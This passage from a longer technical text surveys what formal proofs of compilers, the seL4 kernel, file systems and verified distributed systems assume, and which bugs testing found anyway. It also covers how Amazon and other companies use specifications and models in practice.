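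Csmith is still effective at finding compiler errors. Regehr (2026), one of its creators, discusses a C compiler that the AI model Claude wrote without a proof of correctness. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. The result is little evidence about the value of proof, because the compiler is much less mature than GCC, but it gives an idea of how quickly Csmith finds errors in a compiler that has them.

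Aviation authorities now give weight to CompCert's proof. In March 2026 the project announced that CompCert had qualified for use on a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, and that for the first time using a compiler had counted towards certifying critical flight software.

When a program's source code is itself verified, a verified compiler helps only if both proofs use the same definition of C, and they may not. In one case that Monniaux and Boulmé describe, a program declares an array t of four bytes and, on the same line, a second array as long as t. CompCert made the second array three bytes long because it took the length from a different t declared earlier in the file. A proof about the source code based on the C standard would have used a length of four. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified operating system kernel seL4, said that one reason not to rely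 on CompCert was that his team could not be certain its assumptions about C matched their own. He therefore considered it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and prove that the resulting machine code matches the source.

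## What the proofs of kernels and file systems assume

An operating system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so one fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. Heiser's seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps the privileged part small and runs even device drivers as ordinary programs. A program can use memory or send messages only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token of authority. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

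### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does. The executable specification, which comes from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds how the kernel does it, down to the data structures. The third description is the C code, which a tool translates into logic.

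| Description | Lines of source code | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | None | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 |

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Refinement is again the relation C ⊆ S, which means that the specification permits everything users can observe the code doing. The whole proof, including its libraries, is 200,000 lines long.

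The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a call, provided the assumptions hold. It guarantees less about scheduling, because the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. That clause alone would allow a kernel that always idles. The executable specification rules this out by requiring the scheduler to follow priorities, and the C code meets that specification too.

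### Defects that the proof exposed

Before the main work of verifying the kernel's C code began, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that nobody had updated after a change. In one case, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with null, although the controller signals "no interrupt" with the number 255. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first 16 were found by people using the kernel for other purposes, so comparing the two counts doesn't show how well testing finds defects.

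The earlier step, from the abstract to the executable specification, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these changes, roughly 250, to bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest to convenience in the proof. There were more changes due to bugs here than in the C code. A slide by Heiser (2009) gives a slightly higher count, about 150 bugs each in the design and the specification. Verifying the C code then forced 78 more changes to the specifications, 34 of them to make limits of the implementation visible to users.

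This proof could expose errors in a specification because it compared two descriptions of the system, much as the textbook compared two definitions of sortedness. One team wrote the abstract specification while another designed the prototype, and the proof failed wherever the specification and the prototype disagreed.

### Proving security from the specification

Another way to check a specification is to prove that it has properties people care about. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs of integrity, which means that a program can't change anything it has no authority to change, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn anything it has no authority to read. The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove the property for the abstract specification and carry the result over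 to the C code through refinement.

Confidentiality was harder because it concerns pairs of runs. Roughly, if two machine states look the same to program P, they must still look the same to P after one step from each. If the running program is allowed to send P information, this requirement applies only when the starting states also look the same to that program. The starting states may differ in every other respect.

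Refinement doesn't always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a public variable to either 0 or 1. An implementation could set it to the opposite of another program's secret bit, which would meet the specification but reveal the secret. Klein and colleagues therefore had to remove every such choice that a program could observe, which took 18.5 person-months, including repairs to older proofs. They also replaced the scheduler, because its decisions could reveal what other programs were doing.

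The proof uncovered other channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team dealt with most of them by restricting how the system may be configured. For example, confidentiality requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. This leaves part of the work of ensuring confidentiality to whoever sets up the system, but the kernel's developers stated exactly what that person must do.

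### Which assumptions remain

In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling and hardware were correct. The largest assumption removed since then is that the compiler is correct. A tool translates the finished machine code into logic and uses automatic solvers to prove, function by function, that it matches the C code. Users then have to trust this tool instead of the whole compiler and linker.

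seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* publishes the current list.

| Assumption | What has become of it |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | Discharged on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors |
| The assembly code is correct | Still assumed, about 340 lines on ARM |
| The boot code is correct | Still assumed, about 1,200 lines; the team proved an earlier version's design |
| Cache and address-translation operations are correct and don't affect the kernel's behaviour | Still assumed |
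| The hardware works as the model predicts | Still assumed |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | Still assumed; someone must verify their drivers |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow | Needed only for confidentiality, and known to be false |

The compiler entry relies on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which names the two processor families. The main proofs also cover only some versions of the kernel. According to Heiser (2026), they apply to a single processor core. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, did not complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) until August 2026.

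The seL4 team discovered one assumption by accident, when the verified kernel crashed after they first compiled it with CompCert. Their linker scripts, which control how the pieces of a program fit together in memory, relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. The fault was easy to fix and was not in CompCert, but nobody had noticed the assumption while everyone used GCC.

Hardware can also behave in ways the model rules out. Klein and colleagues often saw one development board deliver interrupts that the kernel had switched off. This never happens in the model, so code to handle it looks useless, and a programmer tidying the code would delete it. They suggest adding the fault to the model so that people can prove the kernel handles it correctly.

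### Faults reported since the proof

seL4's page about its proofs reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. The project's release notes show where people have found faults instead. The notes for version 13, seL4 (2024), version 14, seL4 (2025), and version 16, seL4 (2026), list seven security-relevant faults.

| Version | Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Crash when sending an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor | Unverified multicore configuration on Arm |
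| 13 | Crash during cache maintenance on a page without write access | Unverified configuration on 64-bit Arm |
| 13 | Erased memory still readable in its old state by bypassing the cache | Cache handling on some Arm platforms |
| 14 | Crash after wrong bookkeeping for virtual processors | Unverified configuration on x86 |
| 16 | Crash during cache maintenance on a page that is no longer mapped | Cache handling on 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations |
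| 16 | A virtual machine and its monitor can together run code with kernel privileges | Unverified configuration on x86 |
| 16 | One thread can overwrite another's value in a processor register | Context switching on Arm, including verified configurations |

Four of the faults were in configurations that nobody had proved correct. The other three were in cache handling or context switching (swapping one thread's registers for another's), which the proofs assume are correct.

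This comparison between verified and unverified software is fairly natural, because the same project maintains both, and it favours the reduction hypothesis. But it is rough, because the unverified configurations include difficult features such as multicore operation and virtual machines on x86, and would probably have had more faults anyway.

The crash in version 16's notes affected every earlier version. A program with enough authority over memory could end up with a stale capability, one for a page the kernel had already unmapped. If the program then requested cache maintenance on that page, the kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so the processor faulted while running the kernel and the whole system stopped.

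The theorem that the kernel never crashes is still true because it is conditional on the assumption about cache operations. According to the published list, that assumption holds if the kernel uses these operations correctly. The assumption was therefore partly about the kernel's own code, where the check was missing, even though it seemed to be about the hardware.

The count of zero defects includes departures from the specification but not errors in the specification itself. The notes for version 14 describe a fault found during the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. The kernel could sometimes undo changes that a virtual machine's monitor had made to timer registers. Proofcraft had announced the proof of functional correctness for 64-bit Arm in 2024, a year before the integrity proof. The earlier proof therefore either allowed this behaviour or assumed that the code responsible for it was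 correct.

seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers "Yes, of course, and no, of course not" to the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs.

### Timing channels, Spectre and Meltdown

The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover time, because none of seL4's formal models include it. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory that programs may share. Suppose one program fills the cache if a secret bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. A second program, which isn't allowed to receive anything from the first, can time its own memory accesses. If they are slow, the first program has pushed the second program's data out of the cache, so the bit is 1. Neither program has read memory without permission, and the theorem still holds.

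Klein and colleagues stated in 2014 that seL4 had known timing channels. Clearing the shared state whenever the kernel switches between programs would close many of them, but the hardware doesn't always allow it. Sison (2026) reports that on the x86 and Arm processors tested in earlier work, many parts of the processor's internal state had no instruction to clear them. Some of those parts couldn't be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Sison and colleagues are now adding requirements for closing timing channels to seL4's proofs. The proofs will then also have to assume that the processor's instructions for clearing state work correctly.

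Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited the same kind of leak on a much larger scale. To save time, processors execute some instructions before determining whether the program should run them. If it shouldn't, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read secret data this way and then recover the data by timing memory accesses. Coopersmith (2026), in a message to a security mailing list, cites these flaws as a case where formal proofs gave no protection, because processors "did things differently than our models of them assumed they did".

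The attacks break secrecy, but they only read data. They don't let a program write where it shouldn't, so integrity still holds, and the kernel's instructions still produce the results that the model predicts. The false assumption was that the hardware model includes every channel. In 2014 Klein and colleagues had correctly warned that an undocumented hardware feature might let programs communicate despite the theorem, but the warning was too general to help anyone find such a feature.

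### A file system proved to survive crashes

A file system has to handle a power failure that interrupts an operation when only some of its changes have reached the disk. FSCQ, which researchers at MIT presented in 2015, has a Coq proof that recovery after a crash at any point leaves the disk in a state the specification allows. The developers extract the verified core to Haskell and run it behind a shim layer.

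In 2018 the developers of CrashMonkey, a testing tool, found that FSCQ could still lose data. CrashMonkey runs a short series of file operations, simulates a crash and compares the recovered files with what should have survived. The loss occurred after a call to fdatasync, which programs use to make sure a file's data is safely on disk. An optimisation in the shim layer caused the loss. In 2019 another tool, Hydra, found another FSCQ bug.

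### Written and unnoticed assumptions

Ringer and colleagues say one benefit of verification is that it can make explicit which parts of a system people are trusting. For example, seL4's list of assumptions lets someone checking the kernel concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly code, the boot code and the cache operations, and leave aside thousands of lines of proved C.

A proof assistant helps make such a list complete by accepting a theorem only when people have stated every hypothesis the proof uses. But it can't make them state assumptions about what the model leaves out. For example, a model without time can't express an assumption about timing. The project admits to a similar gap in its treatment of how the kernel accesses its own memory, where "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

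The team noticed the assumption in the linker scripts only when it changed compilers, much as Priya and colleagues exposed errors in Amazon's proofs by changing the memory model. Listing an assumption doesn't test it either. Correct cache handling had been on the list since 2009, but the crash on 32-bit Arm wasn't fixed until July 2026, in a release that focused on validating assumptions. The next major release, version 17, followed an audit. In the announcement, the seL4 project thanked Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, for reporting a number of issues, and said the audit had strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

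## Unverified code and unstated guarantees in verified distributed systems

seL4 and FSCQ each run on one computer. A distributed system consists of several computers that work together over a network, so a proof about one also needs assumptions about messages that arrive late, twice or not at all. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, report a search for bugs in three such systems, in the proved code and in what surrounds it. They knew of only one earlier study that had looked for bugs in a verified implementation, the Csmith tests of CompCert.

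### What the three systems prove

A service often runs on several machines, called replicas, that hold copies of the same data, so that it keeps running if one fails. The replicas follow a protocol, a set of rules about which messages to send and when to act on them. These protocols are hard to implement correctly because crashes and delayed messages can combine in many ways.

*IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research, presented a method for verifying distributed systems in 2015. Its larger example is a library that takes an ordinary program, such as a counter, and runs it on several replicas. The library's specification requires linearizability, which the paper defines as giving the same outputs as a single machine that runs the program one request at a time. The team wrote the library in Dafny, a language whose verifier relies on the solver Z3. One proof shows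 that an abstract description of the protocol meets the specification, and another shows that the code follows that description, down to the bytes of each packet. Both proofs allow for a network that delays, drops or duplicates packets.

They also proved a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. A client that keeps sending a request will get a reply, as long as enough replicas keep running and the network eventually delivers messages promptly.

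*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos et al., 2015) lets developers prove a program correct for a reliable network and then convert it for a less reliable one. Its introductory example is a server that lends a lock to one program at a time. Suppose program A has returned the lock and borrowed it again, and program B is waiting for it. If the network delivers a second copy of A's message returning the lock, the server gives the lock to B while A still holds it. Verdi can wrap the server in code that numbers every message and ignores repeats, and a general proof shows that the wrapped server keeps its guarantee.

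Fonseca and colleagues studied a much more elaborate wrapper of this kind, which uses a protocol called Raft to provide linearizability even when machines crash. *Planning for change in a formal verification of the Raft consensus protocol* (Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, 2016) completed the wrapper's proof. Verdi has no liveness proofs.

Lesani, Bell and Chlipala (2016) verified a key-value store in *Chapar*, a database that keeps one value under each key. The store guarantees causal consistency, which is weaker than linearizability. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who can read the message must also be able to see the photo. They proved causal consistency for two published algorithms and built a checker for programs that use the store. Both Chapar and Verdi consist of Coq code extracted to OCaml, plus an OCaml shim that handles the network.

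### The search and its results

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation of all three systems, listed the assumptions they found and worked out how each might fail. They tested for these failures with debuggers, test programs and a fuzzer that interfered with the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months and included looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols. The developers confirmed every problem the team reported, though they disputed whether one was a bug.

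| System | Lines of code and proof | Bugs in the shim layer | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 108,000 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol. Xi Wang, who worked on the study, had also helped build Verdi, the system with the most bugs.

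Fonseca and colleagues stress that the bugs cluster at the interface between verified code and everything else, in components that are typically a few hundred lines long. This partly reflects the study's scope, which excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. The researchers acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs in other parts of the trusted computing base.

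### Messages that arrive twice

Five of the shim-layer bugs involved communication. The one that broke Chapar's main guarantee came from the same kind of fault as in the lock example.

Chapar's proof models the network as a collection of messages in transit. Messages can arrive in any order, and a message that no server picks up counts as lost. The model removes a message from the collection when a server applies it, so no message can arrive twice. However, the shim layer sent messages over UDP, a network protocol that can deliver the same packet more than once.

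In one of Chapar's two algorithms, each server numbers its changes and labels each one with a list of the earlier changes it depends on. A server that receives a change waits until it has every change on the list. With three servers A, B and C, this can go wrong as follows.

1. A stores "NA" under a key. This is A's change 1, and its list is empty.
2. A stores "Request" under the same key as change 2.
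3. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. This change depends on A's change 2.
4. C receives all three changes and applies them in order.
5. The network delivers A's change 1 to C again. Its list is empty, so C applies it at once and overwrites "Request" with "NA".

A client of C can now read the reply but not the request it answers. Chapar's other algorithm would have prevented this, because its servers apply a change only if it is numbered exactly one higher than the last change from the same sender.

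The theorem is still true, because it concerns a network that never duplicates messages. Lesani and colleagues had listed the match between their model and the real network among the things a user must trust. When they heard about the bug, they replied that causal consistency holds if communication works as the model describes, and suggested fixes such as not using UDP. But they had also written the shim layer, so this environment assumption was partly about their own code, like the seL4 assumption about cache operations.

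Chapar's shim layer also never resent lost packets, so clients of a server that missed a change might never see it, or any later change that depended on it. This doesn't violate causal consistency, because Chapar's model allows for packet loss, but nobody had proved that changes eventually arrive. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a bug in the shim layer, though one could also call it a missing requirement in the specification.

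Verdi's shim layer used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not account for those characters inside a client's own text. If a client requested a key whose name contained a line break followed by another command, the server would execute both commands. It then sent two replies where the client expected one, so every later request received the previous command's reply. In the team's test, a request for key 1 returned the value of key 2, left over from the hidden command, and a request for key 2 then returned the value of key 1.

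The shim layer also relied on a single network read to return a complete request, so the server failed with an error when only part of the request had arrived.

The last communication bug came from OCaml's standard library. When a Chapar server tried to send a message too large for a UDP packet, the attempt failed, but the beginning of the message stayed in the library's buffer. It could then become the start of a later message, so other servers stored data that no client had sent. The library's documentation didn't mention this behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues reported it to OCaml's developers, who confirmed the problem and began discussing fixes.

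### Crashes, snapshots and long absences

Only Verdi stored its data on disk, and three of its bugs involved that storage. Wilcox and colleagues modelled a restart with a function that determines which parts of a server's state survive a crash. On a real machine, the shim layer has to preserve those parts.

The shim layer recorded each event in a log. After every 1,000 events, it saved a snapshot of the server's whole state and emptied the log. But it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If the machine crashed between these steps after 2,000 events, the effects of the first 1,000 were lost, and the log of the next 1,000 recorded changes to a state that no longer existed. The fix is to delete the old snapshot only once the new one is safely on disk, so that a crash at any moment leaves a complete snapshot.

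The other disk bugs also appeared when a server restarted. If a crash had cut off the last log entry, the server crashed again each time it tried to read the log, until an administrator deleted the incomplete entry. If the server couldn't open the snapshot file for any reason, such as having too many files open, it ran as if no snapshot had ever existed. Fonseca and colleagues got servers to answer clients as though nothing had happened before the crash.

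Three more bugs appeared when a replica returned after an absence and asked for everything it had missed. If it had missed about 200 requests, the reply was too large for its buffer, and the replica crashed. At about 2,500, the reply exceeded the maximum size of a UDP packet, and the leader, the replica that coordinates the others, stopped responding to clients. With those two bugs fixed, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed when the returning replica had missed more than 500,000 requests.

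That last crash happened in code extracted from the verified core. A function built the list of missing entries by calling itself once per entry, and each call used stack memory. The proof did not cover the function's memory use, so the theorem about its results holds only on a machine with enough memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the environment in which the OCaml code runs and count it among the shim-layer bugs. The fault could be serious, since a returning replica could crash each server in turn.

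IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs. It has the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and its developers had proved, for instance, that every message fits into a UDP packet. This is some evidence that extending proofs to the code at a system's edges removes bugs there. But Hawblitzel and colleagues list crash recovery among the features IronFleet still lacks, so it could not have had bugs like Verdi's disk bugs.

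### A request that takes effect twice

A client that gets no reply can't determine whether the network lost its request or the reply, so it sends the request again. If the request was "add 1 to the counter" and the replicas execute both copies, the counter goes up by 2. Libraries like IronFleet's usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and recognising repeats, which provides a guarantee called exactly-once semantics. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it.

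Fonseca and colleagues showed this by changing seven lines of the code so that it no longer recognised repeats, and the changed program still passed verification. They also combined the library's specification with the example counter's and proved in Dafny that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

The developers agreed that the guarantee was missing and said they already knew. They didn't consider it a bug, because linearizability as they understood it doesn't include exactly-once semantics, and the program running on the replicas could itself recognise repeats. They added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. Fonseca and colleagues maintain that it is a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to provide the guarantee and would give wrong results without it.

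The original paper partly supports the developers. Hawblitzel and colleagues describe the library's store of earlier replies as a way to avoid unnecessary work, and a single machine that received the same request twice might well execute it twice. But their liveness theorem covers only a client that sends its request repeatedly, and the specification allows each repeat to take effect. They also presented the library as suitable for services on which many other services depend. By the criterion applied earlier to leftpad and WPA2, the omission is therefore a defect in the specification, because the developers themselves had said that the intended use required repeats.

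The specification is only 85 lines long, and Hawblitzel and colleagues said this made it easy to inspect for correctness. But Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults, write that the missing guarantee was not obvious to them at first.

The other specification bug was a wrong clause in Chapar's photo example. The client program reads the post and, if it is "Uploaded", reads the photo. It should then have asserted that the photo is not empty, but it asserted that the *post* is not empty, which is always true at that point. Unlike Amazon's faulty assertion about priority queues, which never ran, this one ran but could not fail. The developers agreed to correct it.

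Both specification bugs, like the six errors in Amazon's proofs, would have let a faulty program pass verification. Neither made the existing servers return wrong results.

### A build tool that misread a crash

The most alarming tool bug was in NuBuild, which builds IronFleet from its source files. NuBuild runs Dafny on each file, reads Dafny's output, and builds the program if it finds no error messages. Dafny itself runs Z3.

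If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. The summary counted only errors that the prover had found, so after a crash the count was zero. Because NuBuild checked only the summary, it then built any program without a warning, even one that asserted "false".

Fonseca and colleagues found this bug because another one triggered it. The published version of IronFleet combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Someone who downloaded it and changed the code could have believed that the changes had passed verification, especially as the build took about as long as usual. The fault could also appear occasionally on a working installation. NuBuild can spread its work over many machines, and if Z3 ran out of memory on one of them, the files checked there would pass without being proved.

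The third tool bug was similar. If a user interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files had verified, but in this case no program was built. The developers fixed all three bugs.

The two bugs that made tools falsely report success were outside the part that handles proofs. Keeping that part small doesn't help if a script around it misreads its output. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that tools treat anything unexpected as a failed proof.

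### Testing what the proofs leave out

The team turned what it had learned into PK (Panacea Kit), a set of tests for the trusted computing base rather than the verified core. To test Verdi's shim layer, PK replaces the proved code with small test programs that check whether messages arrive unaltered and whether the log is intact after a restart. Meanwhile, a fuzzer between the program and the operating system reorders and duplicates packets, cuts disk writes short and returns false error messages. Other tests give the verification tools tasks that should fail and check that they do.

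PK also includes negative tests for specifications, which break the program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. If it does, the broken part was doing something the specification does not require. The tool randomly changes conditions, blocks updates to data or deletes statements.

Fonseca and colleagues ran it on three IronFleet functions. Finding a change that stopped the program from recognising repeats but still verified took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. Most random changes fail, partly because IronFleet describes the protocol separately from the code, and a change has to match in both places. The developers also have to choose which functions to test, and here the team already knew what was missing. A change that still verifies may indicate a problem with the specification, but doesn't prove one, since a program may do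 more than its specification requires for good reasons, such as speed.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the assertion about the post and the interrupted verifier. The team built PK after finding these bugs, so the figure shows that simple tests can catch these kinds of bugs, but not how many unknown bugs PK would find.

### Protocol bugs in unverified systems

To find out which bugs verification might prevent, Fonseca and colleagues also examined bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They kept only confirmed reports, leaving out those of low severity or with no effect on correctness. They give a total of 555, although their figures for the separate components add up to 549.

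| Component | Reported bugs |
|---|---|
| Storage on a single machine | 230 |
| Management tools | 160 |
| Client library | 42 |
| Adding and removing machines | 32 |
| Concurrency within one machine | 24 |
| Logging and snapshots | 21 |
| Communication | 17 |
| Protocol | 12 |
| Recovery | 8 |
| Configuration | 3 |

All four unverified systems had protocol bugs, while a long search found none in the verified systems. This difference is the study's main evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues explain it partly by redundancy, since a mistake in proved code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

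They warn against comparing the totals. The unverified systems are mature products with large teams, many complex features and many users, while the verified ones are research prototypes. The team also used different methods, searching the verified systems by hand but only reading reports about the others.

Even the contrast in protocol bugs rests on small numbers. Eight of the 12 were in Cassandra, the largest system, and LogCabin, the smallest, had one. If each verified system had on average one protocol bug that the search could have found, and such bugs occurred independently, the chance of finding none in all three would be about 5%. Finding none would therefore be surprising if the proofs had made no difference, but the numbers are too small to estimate how large the difference is.

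The reports also bear on whether verification merely displaces bugs. The unverified systems had 46 bugs in communication, logging and recovery, the areas where Verdi's and Chapar's shim layers went wrong. Programmers make mistakes there whether or not anyone has proved the protocol, so nothing suggests that proof had moved the mistakes there from somewhere else. This favours the reduction hypothesis, but the reduction may be modest. Only about 2% of the reports concern protocol bugs, while about 70% concern storage and management tools, and none of the three verified systems covers most of those features. However, these counts don't reflect how much harm each bug did, and a protocol bug can corrupt every replica.

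### Later work on specifications

*IronSpec*, a 2024 paper by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, addresses the problem of specifications like IronFleet's. It reverses the negative test by leaving the program as it is and changing the specification, for example by replacing ≤ with <. If the program still satisfies a changed specification that rules out something the original allowed, it does more than the original requires, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters. Specifications are shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. The tool can also discard any change that only weakens the specification, since a program that met the original will also meet the weaker version.

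They combined this with a simpler automatic check and with small hand-written proofs about particular inputs and outputs. Applied to six published verified systems, these methods revealed ten specification bugs, at least one in each system, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. The systems include QBFT, a protocol that computers use to agree on a blockchain's contents, and a protocol for sharing one blockchain participant's work among several machines.

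The simpler check flags outputs that a specification constrains only in part or not at all. It helped find five of the ten bugs, including one in a formal specification of Ethereum 2.0, a version of the Ethereum blockchain, and two in an encryption library from AWS. The library's specification for encryption was so weak that a program returning a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. In all five cases the existing code appeared to be correct, as it had been in IronFleet.

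## What industrial teams report about writing formal specifications

Most of the developers in the studies so far wrote specifications to prove code against them. Engineers in companies more often specify a design and look for mistakes in it, without proving anything about the code. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers there began doing this in 2011 with TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic.

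A TLA+ specification describes every sequence of steps that a design allows, along with the properties those sequences should have. A model checker explores every state that a small version of the system, such as one with three servers, can reach, and reports any sequence that violates a property. This doesn't prove that the properties hold for systems of every size.

The engineers who worked on the systems wrote the specifications themselves. By 2014, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. People from entry level up had got useful results within two to three weeks, some working in their evenings and weekends. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components.

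| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (a database), replication | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
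| Lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 bug |

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had already tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data but took at least 35 steps to trigger. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it.

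The model checker missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers hadn't given it a liveness property to check.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the paper, reports that engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone could know that the code matched the verified design. Its answer is "we do not know". It argues that specifications are still worth writing because code that faithfully implements a wrong design will also be wrong.

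### Ambiguities that the writing exposed

One Amazon engineer's second specification revealed several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation, but no bugs. Newcombe and colleagues think writing a specification helps because designers have to start by stating what must go right, including everything the design needs from the network and the disks. Designers usually start by planning for the case where nothing fails, then try to imagine what might go wrong.

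Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes the company's experience writing specifications for clients. When asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients often reply that they have never thought about that situation. Their existing documents may be a two-slide deck or 7,000 pages of requirements, and when the system contradicts them, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter or that the team changed its mind six months ago. Galois calls it a cliché of the field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs.

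Category Labs gave a detailed example in 2026, when it described its work on its own blockchain, Monad. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them. When they accept a transaction from Alice, they have only her balance from about three blocks earlier. If she has spent the money since then, she can't pay the transaction fee, and the whole chain halts. The designers therefore decided to reserve 10 units of currency in each account for fees. With some exceptions, the software would cancel any transaction that spent part of the reserve on something else.

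The first written design applied this check only to the account that sent the transaction. But Alice can authorise a program to spend from her account, and a transaction sent by Bob can run that program. Bob's transaction could then empty Alice's account without triggering the check. Category Labs found the error before anyone had written the code, while modelling the design in Coq (now called Rocq) and trying to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025.

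In this case a proof exposed the error, but Category Labs now recommends writing down the property and looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof. It tried this on a later bug in the C++ code. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug when it had only the code and the prose design. It produced a false proof sketch when it was given a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample to the same specification. This was a single case, and Category Labs says it has run too few trials to draw definite conclusions.

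### Models that run beside the production code

By 2021 Amazon was also using specifications to test code. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues describe ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on individual disks, in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). They considered a full proof impractical because ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of Rust code and changes constantly.

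The team wrote a reference model for each component, a much simpler program with the same interface. For example, the real index, which records where each piece of data is, is a complicated tree spread over the disk, while its model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. A test generates a random series of operations, such as storing a value, reading it back, reclaiming unused space and restarting. It applies each operation to both programs and compares the results. The model also defines which recent changes the real program may lose in a crash. A separate tool checks what happens when several operations overlap.

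The models have only 450 lines, though the code that runs the comparisons has over 8,000. Two specialists worked on them full-time for nine months, and a third for three months.

The checks stopped 16 faults from reaching customers. Five concerned ordinary operation, five concerned crashes and six concerned overlapping operations. Two of the 16 were in the reference models. One model was not updated correctly after a crash, and another could reuse an identifier that other code assumed was unique. The test that exposed the first of these began with 61 operations, which the tool cut to six.

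Amazon's authorization language, Cedar, combines this kind of testing with proof. An application's developers write policies, which Cedar evaluates to decide whether to allow a request, such as Alice's request to read a list. It allows the request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Before using a policy, developers can run it through a validator, which should reject any policy that could cause a type error, such as comparing two users with "less than".

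*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and 5,714 lines of proofs about it. The team proved, for example, that "forbid" always overrides "permit", and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. The production code is a separate 15,693-line Rust program. Every day Amazon runs millions of random policies and requests through both programs and compares the results. It also tests some properties on the Rust code alone, especially for the parser, which has no model.

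| Method | Bugs found | Where they lay |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Random comparison of model and production code | 10 | 6 in evaluating requests, 4 in the validator |
| Random tests of the production code alone | 11 | 6 in parsing and printing policies, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. Four were in the validator or the part that evaluates policies, three were in parsers, and two were in the public interface. One of the nine, which kept the validator from ever finishing on certain very unlikely inputs, was also among the four bugs found through proof. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates, and writing that proof exposed the bug.

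According to the published descriptions, one of the ten disagreements between model and code came from an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address, and two came from errors in the Rust code. The other seven are described only as differences between the two programs, although at least one came from a faulty Rust package for reading addresses.

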